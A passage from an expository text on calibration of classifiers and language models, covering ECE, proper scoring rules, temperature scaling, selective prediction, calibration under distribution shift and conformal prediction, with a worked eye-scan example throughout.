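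A classifier can be calibrated without its confidence showing which answers are more likely to be wrong. For example, two versions of the eye-scan classifier give the same answers, and the developers test both on their own mix of scans. The first version assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer, which matches its overall accuracy. The second assigns 0.9 to its answers on clear scans and 0.7 to those on blurred ones, which matches its accuracy on each kind. Both versions are calibrated, but a doctor can use only the second version's confidence to decide which answers to double-check.

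### The base-rate predictor

A predictor that always outputs a label's overall frequency, called its base rate, is calibrated on any data with that base rate. Suppose the screening clinic from earlier, where 10% of patients have the disease, uses a program that ignores the scan and always answers "healthy" with confidence 0.9. The program is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its accuracy is ten points higher than the eye-scan classifier's. But it misses every diseased patient, and its output is the same for everyone, so it can't help the clinic tell who is more likely to be ill.

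The base-rate program cannot rank its right answers above its wrong ones. AUROC measures this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Because the program gives every case the same confidence, every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the value for guessing.

The second version of the eye-scan classifier does better. On 1,000 of the developers' scans, it is right on 450 clear scans and 350 blurred ones, and wrong on 50 clear scans and 150 blurred ones. If we pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random, the probability that the right one comes from a clear scan and the wrong one from a blurred scan is 0.5625 × 0.75 = 0.42. The probability that they tie, because both come from the same kind of scan, is 0.47. The AUROC is therefore 0.42 + 0.47/2, or about 0.66.

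A model can also rank its answers well by confidence without being calibrated. If a version reported 0.60 confidence on clear scans and 0.55 on blurred ones, its AUROC would still be 0.66, even though its confidence would be 30 points too low on the clear scans and 15 points too low on the blurred ones.

### All the probabilities, and every subgroup

Calibration of the top answer can hide errors that cancel between classes. Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of eyes "diseased" and half "healthy", each with confidence 0.8. It is right on 90% of the eyes it labels diseased and 70% of those it labels healthy, so its overall accuracy of 80% matches its confidence. But it gives the eyes it labels healthy a 20% chance of disease, and 30% of them are diseased. Class-wise calibration rules this out by requiring the probabilities for each class to match that class's frequency separately.

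With three or more classes, a stricter requirement applies to the whole vector of probabilities. If a classifier gives "healthy", "mild" and "severe" the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three classes must occur in those proportions among all the scans that receive exactly those probabilities. Lane notes that this can matter for safety when the right action depends on an unlikely outcome with serious consequences. For example, a clinic that refers patients urgently whenever the probability of "severe" reaches 10% needs that 10% to be correct, even though "severe" is never the top answer at that level.

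Errors can also cancel between groups of patients. The version that attaches 0.8 to every scan is 10 points too low on clear scans and 10 points too high on blurred ones. Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-trustworthy Models*, study a condition that excludes this, which they call local calibration. Let $f(Z)$ be the probability that a model assigns to a two-way outcome $Y=1$, and let $X$ be a set of features that someone cares about, such as age and race. The model is locally calibrated on $X$ if

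$$\Pr(Y=1\mid X=x,\ f(Z)=\alpha)=\alpha\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } \alpha.$$

The features in $X$ need not be model inputs, so an auditor can check a scan classifier's calibration across ages even if the classifier never receives the patient's age. A related condition, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection.

Vashistha and Farahi test for local calibration by comparing pairs of cases. They multiply the two errors (each the outcome minus the stated probability) and weight the product by how similar the cases are in their features and stated probabilities. If similar cases tend to have errors of the same sign, the weighted products are positive on average. Suppose we use the crude kernel from earlier, which compares scans only by sharpness, and the outcome is whether the answer is right. For the version that always gives 0.8, the average error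 is +0.1 on clear scans and −0.1 on blurred ones. Half of all pairs match in sharpness, and the average product in a matching pair is 0.01, so the statistic is 0.005. The statistic is zero for the version that gives 0.9 on clear scans and 0.7 on blurred ones.

Vashistha and Farahi also show why overall scores can mislead. They trained two models on data from the 2019 American Housing Survey to predict whether a household owns its home, and used the probabilities to estimate the average age of homeowners. Over 200 random splits of the data, the model with better accuracy and calibration scores gave a biased estimate of the average age, while the other model's estimate was unbiased. This can happen when a model's probabilities are right on average but too high for some ages and too low for others.

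Calibration within finer groups is a stronger guarantee and takes more data to check. If the developers divide 2,000 scans into ten patient groups and ten levels of confidence, each combination has 20 scans on average, and Hoeffding's margin for a combination of that size is about 30 percentage points. If each group were a single possible input, a locally calibrated model would have to give the true probability of the label for every input, which no realistic amount of test data could confirm.

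### Expected calibration error

Classifiers usually give a range of confidences, and few answers have exactly the same one. Developers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated classifier's points lie close to the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ answers in bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

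$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

which is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The table applies it to a third version of the eye-scan classifier, tested on 1,000 scans.

| Confidence | Scans | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
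| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.016 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. The largest gap, 8 percentage points, is the maximum calibration error, which some developers prefer when poor calibration in one bin could cause serious harm.

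ECE depends on the bins. If the developers merge the first two rows, the new bin has average confidence 0.61 and accuracy 0.61, so its gap is zero and the ECE falls to 0.032, although the classifier hasn't changed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that a bin can hide opposite errors. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE because each holds few answers. With 20 answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy misses the true one by 7 points on average, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would seem to have an ECE of about 7 points.

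One way to choose the number of bins is to keep adding them for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) takes this rule from earlier work. The table breaks the rule because accuracy drops from 62% to 60% between the first two rows, though with only 100 scans in each, that drop could easily be chance. No choice of bins removes the difficulty entirely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, no estimator is sure to approach the true value as data accumulate without some assumption about the predictor or the data. ECE figures are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same binning method and similar amounts of data.

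### The Brier score and log loss

The base-rate program has an ECE of zero, so developers who looked only at ECE could choose it over a useful classifier. Developers usually also report at least one proper scoring rule, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster states the true probability. The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules that don't need bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.

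| Version of the eye-scan classifier | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every scan | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for clear scans, 0.7 for blurred | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Both scores favour the more informative version. For the Brier score, the reason is visible if we split it into two parts. Write $a(c)$ for the accuracy among answers with confidence $c$. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-a(c))^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)(1-a(c))\bigr].$$

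The first part is a squared calibration error, which is zero for both versions. The second part is large when accuracy at a given confidence level is near 0.5 and small when accuracy is close to 0 or 1. It is 0.16 for the first version and 0.15 for the second (the average of 0.09 and 0.21).

The Brier score can't replace ECE because it mixes calibration with accuracy. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and always gives confidence 1 has a Brier score of 0.05, better than either version above, even though it gives no warning of its errors. Its log loss is infinite, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. For the same reason, a few badly mislabelled test cases can dominate the log loss.

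### Temperature scaling

A developer who finds that a classifier is overconfident can often correct it without retraining. Before a neural network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities, and temperature scaling adds a single positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j/T}}.$$

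With $T=1$, these are the original probabilities. A higher temperature brings them closer together. If the logits are 3 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy", the confidence is 0.95 at $T=1$ and 0.82 at $T=2$. Developers find the temperature as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labelled cases that were not part of its training, and record the logits.
2. Compute the log loss on those cases for different values of $T$.
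3. Keep the value with the lowest log loss, and divide the logits of all later inputs by it.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the search for the best temperature $T$ is easy because the log loss is convex in $1/T$ and so has no misleading local minima. They also show that someone who has only the probabilities can use their logarithms instead of the logits and get the same result. The method fails if the classifier makes no errors on the calibration cases, because the log loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. If the classifier made no errors only because the sample was small, the method makes overconfidence worse. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence.

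Temperature scaling became standard after Guo and colleagues tested it in 2017. They found that a 110-layer image network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while a much older 5-layer design had 4.9%. Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix of parameters raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it overfitted the calibration cases. Guo and colleagues traced part of the miscalibration to training. Once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test data got worse.

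Some large networks are well calibrated. Lane cites work by Minderer and colleagues in which recent image models, especially those without the convolutions of older designs, were among the best calibrated. But long training can still worsen calibration. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration throughout the training of two image models and the fine-tuning of Llama3-8B, a language model. In all three, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

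Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number. The largest logit stays the largest, so the classifier's answers never change. With two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence doesn't change either, because confidence depends only on the logit margin (the gap between the two logits), and an input with a larger margin has higher confidence at every temperature.

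With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has probability 0.60 on its top class and 0.40 on a single rival, while another has 0.65 on its top class and 0.05 on each of seven rivals. At $T=2$, the first input's confidence falls to 0.55 and the second's to 0.34, because softening adds more total probability to many small rivals than to one large one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on when models should abstain, argues that such reversals are rare in practice. Temperature scaling can therefore make predictions with confidence 0.9 correct about 90% of the time, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It can't separate them at all for the base-rate program, which gives the same output for every scan.

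### Answering only when confidence is high

A clinic can use confidence to decide which scans to leave to a doctor. In selective prediction, the classifier answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes as the threshold moves. The table below gives five points on the curve for the third version of the eye-scan classifier, and the risk it would have if it were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

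| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 18% | 11% |
| none | 100% | 20% | 20% |

A clinic that can tolerate a 12% error rate could let the classifier handle 60% of its scans. If confidence carried no information about correctness, the risk would be 20% at every coverage, and abstaining on low-confidence scans would not reduce it. Risk estimates at high thresholds are also based on fewer scans. The 7% in the first row comes from 400 scans, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the true risk could be almost 14%, even if the clinic chose the threshold beforehand.

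*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why real curves fall short of perfect ranking. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong. The classifier may also be too simple for the task, its confidence may rank the cases badly, the test sample may be small, and the data may have shifted. In experiments on images and text, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. Better results required a score that reorders the cases, for example by combining several models or using more of the information in the network's features.

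Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold. The version that gives 0.9 and 0.7 and the version that gives 0.60 and 0.55 have identical risk–coverage curves, because the curve depends only on the ranking of the scans. But a clinic that wants to answer only when the answer is at least 85% likely to be right can set the threshold at 0.85 on the calibrated version. With the same threshold on the other version, it would refuse every scan.

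### Getting confidence from a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, that token's probability can serve as the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) among the early evidence that these probabilities are often calibrated in base models, which are models trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions.

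Token probabilities are less helpful with longer answers, which can be worded in many ways. A model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers to the same question, use another language model to reduce each to a short form, and count how often each short form appears. If 70% of the samples reduce to "Paris", the confidence in "Paris" is 0.7.

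They tested this on four datasets with models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Models were often not reliably calibrated after developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train them to follow instructions. Base models also lost calibration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought).

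Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that training calibrates base models by removing errors in confidence that are easy to correct. If a base model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, slightly reducing those probabilities would lower its loss, so training should already have made that change. But the model has to make this adjustment from the first token onwards, which requires predicting its answer before writing it. This is harder with chain of thought, because the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. The researchers prove part of this argument and support the rest with weaker results and experiments.

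Agreement among samples also has limits. Measuring it takes many runs per question, and a model that gives the same false answer every time will have a confidence of 1. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which is the $T$ of temperature scaling applied at each token. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which raising the temperature makes the whole text less varied.

Users can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when a company doesn't release the model's probabilities, but the stated number need not match the model's internal ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and scored the stated confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy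 scored worse than someone who guesses at random and reports the true chance of being right. This can happen because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. A model that is right 70% of the time and always claims certainty has a Brier score of 0.30, while a guesser who picks among four options and states 25% gets 0.19.

The percentages are still informative, since models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) were right more often when they stated higher confidence. Their overconfidence varied with the set of questions, and their confidence changed too little as questions became harder. Models without explicit reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for reasoning models, whose stated confidence also tracked their accuracy more closely. This closer tracking is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that reasoning breaks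 calibration, because they measured agreement among samples rather than stated percentages. Closer tracking also shows only that a model is better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right, and a model can do this while being overconfident throughout.

Training can improve a model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes poor calibration partly to the narrow range of confidences that models state before reinforcement learning, which leaves few alternatives to reward. The paper proposes first training the model to state confidences derived from its own repeated attempts at a question. On 16 benchmarks, this improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

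### When competent people disagree about the label

All these measures assume that each case has one correct label. Suppose ten eye doctors look at a borderline scan, and six call it diseased and four call it healthy. Developers usually record the majority view, "diseased". A classifier that labels a thousand such scans "diseased" with confidence 1 is perfectly calibrated against the recorded labels, even though 40% of the doctors' judgments were "healthy".

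*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that calibration to the majority label is the wrong goal when people disagree about the correct label. It proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the human judgements on each case, including how often people chose each class and how they ranked the classes.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured how much it matters whether a temperature is fitted to single labels or to the full spread of human judgements. One dataset has about 51 human labels for each small photograph, and the other has 100 judgements for each pair of sentences on whether one follows from the other. Dogah tested both temperatures against the human judgements on held-out cases, and the one fitted to single labels always gave a worse Brier score. The average difference was only 0.003 for photographs,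 where people mostly agree, but 0.079 for sentences. Fitting to the spread of judgements gave temperatures up to 3.5 times as high. The models were small by current standards, and on half of the sentence data they were right only about half the time, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

Whether confidence should match the spread of human judgments or the frequency of the actual outcome depends on the trust contract. Whether one sentence follows from another is largely a matter of how people read them, so the spread of readings is a sensible target. For disease, a later examination may settle the question, so a classifier meant to predict disease should match the outcome. If six out of ten doctors see disease in a scan, but 85% of patients whose scans divide doctors this way turn out to have it, the classifier should assign a probability of 0.85, not 0.60.

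## What a shift does to confidence, and which guarantees survive

At the clinic with the old camera, most scans are blurred. The version of the eye-scan classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is right only 72% of the time there, so it is now overconfident by 8 points. The version that gives 0.9 on clear scans and 0.7 on blurred ones stays calibrated because its accuracy on each kind of scan hasn't changed, and its average confidence drops to 0.72 without any adjustment. Both versions had zero calibration error on the developers' data, so measuring that error more precisely would not have shown which one would fail.

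### When calibration survives a change of inputs

Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given an input stays fixed. So does the probability $r(x)$ that the classifier's answer on input $x$ is right. Among all answers with confidence $c$, the share of right answers is the average of $r(x)$ over the inputs that get that confidence:

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid \text{confidence}=c)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(X)\mid \text{confidence}=c\bigr].$$

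A covariate shift changes how often each input appears in this average. If the confidence equals $r(x)$ on every input, then every term in the average is $c$, so the average stays $c$ however the frequencies change. Such a classifier stays calibrated under any covariate shift. The version that always gives 0.8 is miscalibrated at the clinic because its average mixes terms of 0.9 and 0.7, and the clinic has more inputs whose term is 0.7.

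Calibration doesn't require $r(x)$ to match everywhere. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the relation between confidence and outcomes carries over if and only if the average above is the same in both distributions at every confidence level. If the clinic sends more left eyes than the developers had, and the classifier is equally good at both, the average and the calibration stay the same. The condition preserves bad calibration as well as good. In the paper's example, the inputs $x=1$ and $x=-1$ both get a confidence of 0.75, but the true probability is 0.5 at both. A shift that makes one of them more common leaves the classifier 25 points overconfident, as it was before.

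A classifier that is calibrated separately on clear and on blurred scans stays calibrated under any shift that changes only the proportions of the two. Developers therefore have a practical reason to check calibration within groups, though this helps only if the groups they choose match the way the data later change.

A label shift can damage calibration without changing overall accuracy. At the screening clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, the version that always gives 0.8 is still right 80% of the time overall, but its "diseased" answers are right only 31% of the time and its "healthy" answers 97%. If only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the developers' balanced data, the odds of disease after a "diseased" answer were 0.8/0.2 = 4. The prior odds are now 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the new odds are 4/9, a probability of 0.31.

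### High confidence far from the data

The examples so far concern inputs that the developers had at least seen. For inputs unlike anything in the training data, Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a very common kind of network can become arbitrarily confident. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The argument is short:

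1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, the logit of class $k$ is a linear function $v_k\cdot x+a_k$.
2. Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $t$. Because there are finitely many regions, $tx$ eventually enters one and never leaves it.
3. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes $j$ and $k$ is $t\,(v_j-v_k)\cdot x+(a_j-a_k)$. If no two classes have the same $v$, this gap grows in proportion to $t$ for almost every $x$.
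4. Softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1.

With two classes and a logit gap of $0.5t$, the confidence is 0.62 at $t=1$, 0.993 at $t=10$ and 0.99995 at $t=20$. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the logits by 2 only doubles the distance at which an input reaches a given confidence.

The theorem applies most directly to inputs without an upper limit. If a hospital reports all its blood values in units a thousand times smaller, every number the network receives is a thousand times larger, and the network may be almost certain of a meaningless answer. Pixel values have a maximum, so a real photograph can be only so far from the training data. Networks that rescale their internal values to a standard size for each input, as most language models do, also fall outside the theorem. In those cases, we need experiments to find out how confidence behaves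 under realistic shifts.

### What happens to image classifiers

In an early large comparison, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that temperature scaling worked well on data like the training data but frequently failed under even moderate shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same with much newer models for satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random features. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features for each of four datasets. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

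On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and ECE was below 0.04 for both groups of trained encoders. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%. The satellite encoders then had an average ECE of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it, and the general-purpose encoders had 0.241 and 0.251. Nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence. Motion blur did less harm, and 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2 at its third level.

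The eye-scan classifier shows why the temperature didn't help. For the version that always gives 0.8, fitting the temperature on the developers' data gives exactly 1. At the clinic, lowering 0.8 to 0.72 takes a temperature of 1.47. That value can't be worked out from the developers' labels, and a clinic with a different share of blurred scans would need another one.

Lehmann and colleagues also averaged the probabilities from five classifiers. This ensemble reduced the calibration error somewhat under moderate cloud but left most of it. For one encoder, it lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. All five classifiers used the same encoder, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks. Another approach replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty about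 the function it has learned. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

A developer can't avoid the problem by choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean data. When the researchers ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again under the third level of cloud, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clean images, but this gain fell to about zero as the corruption grew, because many of the wrong answers were confident.

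It is still unclear why the satellite encoders did worse. Their internal features changed less when the image was corrupted, which might have kept confidence high as the answers became wrong. But the two groups of encoders also differed in architecture and size, and one satellite encoder with similarly stable features was the least overconfident of all. The clouds were also artificial, and at the highest level they covered the whole image. No method could recover the right label from such an image, though a well-calibrated classifier would assign low confidence to its answer.

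### Language models on new tasks and in new languages

Training a language model to state calibrated confidence on one kind of question also helps on other kinds, but the model can be much less well calibrated on those. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems. Each model stated its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The training rewarded the first confidence for matching the model's success rate on the question, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was right. The table compares the ECE of the second confidence with that of models rewarded only for correct answers. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge.

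| Model size and reward | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7 billion, with both confidence rewards | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion, correct answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30 billion, with both confidence rewards | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The confidence rewards clearly helped on all three unfamiliar sets. But on SimpleQA, where every model was right only about 5% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still 30 to 40 points. The larger model was better calibrated on GPQA but worse on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The two models have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no reason to expect size alone to fix calibration under shift.

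Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two rewards, so that each figure was trained towards the other's target. For the smaller model, the swap barely changed the ECE on mathematics (0.024 instead of 0.028) but raised it on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. Two training methods can therefore have similar calibration on familiar questions and very different calibration on new ones.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrate confidence without using correct answers. They ask a model each calibration question twice and record whether its two answers agree. They then fit a rising step function that turns a raw score, such as the average probability of the tokens in a response, into an estimate of how often the model would agree with itself. They tested nine reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems.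 When the calibration and test questions came from the same set, the method lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities from 0.102 to 0.045. When they came from different sets, the ECE was 0.140, worse than that of the uncalibrated token probabilities.

A score learned from the model's internal state transferred better. Its ECE was 0.046 within the same mathematics set and 0.095 across sets. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, its ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for raw token probabilities. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only calibration to the agreement among the model's own answers, which can be high even when the answer is false, and it holds only while the questions come from one distribution.

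### Recalibrating for the new data

If the shift is a covariate shift and the developers know the importance weights, they can recalibrate on their own labelled data by choosing the temperature with the lowest weighted log loss. For the version of the eye-scan classifier that always gives 0.8, the clinic's weights of 0.2 and 1.8 lead to the correct temperature of 1.47.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested recalibration on language-model judges, which output a probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted each correction on one of eight kinds of task, such as mathematics or code, and applied it to another. Their main experiment had eight judges and 448 such transfers. They counted a transfer as harmful if it gave a worse Brier score than the judge's original probabilities.

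| Correction | Labels it uses | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Old task | 13% |
| Platt scaling (a temperature and a constant shift) | Old task | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | Old task, plus unlabelled new questions | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 cases from the new task | 9% |

The weights made no difference because the tasks hardly overlapped. A domain classifier could usually tell the questions of two tasks apart perfectly, so the old task had no cases that resembled the new ones. Limiting extreme weights to keep the estimate stable left the weights almost equal. Weighting did work in an artificial test with a true covariate shift and plenty of overlap, where the estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, compared with 0.257 for the true weights.

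Sixteen labels from the new task were more useful than everything the researchers could extract from the old one. When a second model supplied the answers, using these labels had a harm rate of 5%. Each transfer had only 24 test questions, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. New-task labels were also more useful for four stronger judges, whose original probabilities were better. For these judges, Platt scaling made more than half of the transfers worse when fitted on the old task but helped on average when fitted on the new one.

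No method can guarantee calibration under shift without assumptions or labels from the new data. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a small example in which all the new inputs look identical. The predictor's answer could be right a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. A method without labels from the new data can't distinguish these two cases, so it must report the same confidence in both, and that confidence is off by at least 25 points in one of them.

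Dong and colleagues propose a training method that avoids importance weights. It groups inputs from both distributions by confidence, estimates the average true probability of each label within each group, and penalises the classifier when the two distributions differ. The estimates come from an additional output layer trained on the old labels, so the method depends on that layer being accurate on the new inputs. An unfamiliar camera could cause the same errors in that layer as in the classifier.

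### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A clinic may not need an exact probability. It may be enough to have a short list of possible diagnoses that contains the correct one 90% of the time. Conformal prediction produces such lists, called prediction sets, from any classifier, and its guarantee doesn't require the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated. The usual version is split conformal prediction, which needs $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training. To miss the correct label at most a share $\alpha$ of the time, the developers do the following:

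1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ seems wrong for input $x$. A simple choice is 1 minus the classifier's probability for $y$.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the $n$ cases.
3. Let $k$ be $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and let the threshold be the $k$-th smallest score. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most the threshold.

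Suppose the classifier grades eyes as healthy, mild or severe, and the clinic wants 80% coverage from nine labelled scans. The scores of the correct grades, in increasing order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.81. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62, and the set contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.38. A scan with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets the set {healthy}. A scan with 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 gets {healthy, mild}, so the doctor can see that the classifier can't separate those two. Coverage of 95% would require at least 19 scans, because with nine, $k$ would be 10 and every set would contain all three grades.

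The proof relies only on exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Consider the $n$ old scores together with the score of the new case's correct label, and assume there are no ties. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. The set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is at most the $k$-th smallest old score, which happens exactly when its rank is at most $k$. The probability of this is

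$$\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Ties can only increase the coverage. The proof does not depend on the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier gives the correct labels high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets large, but the sets still contain the correct label as often as guaranteed.

### Average coverage and coverage for a given input

The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all new cases. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe a model that has memorised its training cases and learned nothing general. If 90% of the new cases are from its training set, it can reach 90% coverage by being right on those and wrong on all the others. Similarly, if the screening clinic asks for 85% coverage and the calibration sample is large, the base-rate program returns {healthy} for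 everyone. This covers the 90% of patients who are healthy and none of those who have the disease.

Ideally, coverage would be at least $1-\alpha$ for every input, but Zhou and colleagues point out that no method can generally guarantee this from a finite sample without strong assumptions or trivially large sets. Developers can guarantee this coverage level within a few groups named in advance by choosing a separate threshold for each group from that group's labelled cases. Smaller groups provide fewer cases for choosing each threshold.

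The table shows conformal prediction applied to the version of the eye-scan classifier that gives 0.9 on clear scans and 0.7 on blurred ones. The score is again 1 minus the probability of the correct label.

| Scan and answer | Score of the correct label | Share at the developers | Share at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, right | 0.1 | 45% | 9% |
| Blurred, right | 0.3 | 35% | 63% |
| Blurred, wrong | 0.7 | 15% | 27% |
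| Clear, wrong | 0.9 | 5% | 1% |

If the developers want 75% coverage and have a large sample, the threshold is 0.3, and each set contains only the classifier's answer. These sets cover 80% of the developers' scans (90% of the clear ones and 70% of the blurred ones). At the clinic they cover 72%, less than the guaranteed 75%. The classifier's confidence is still perfectly calibrated there, but the threshold no longer fits because it was based on the developers' mix of scans.

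In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) built 95% prediction intervals for numerical outcomes on nine datasets. They then simulated a shift by weighting the test cases according to their position along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even small shifts of this kind often brought coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

### Keeping coverage under shift

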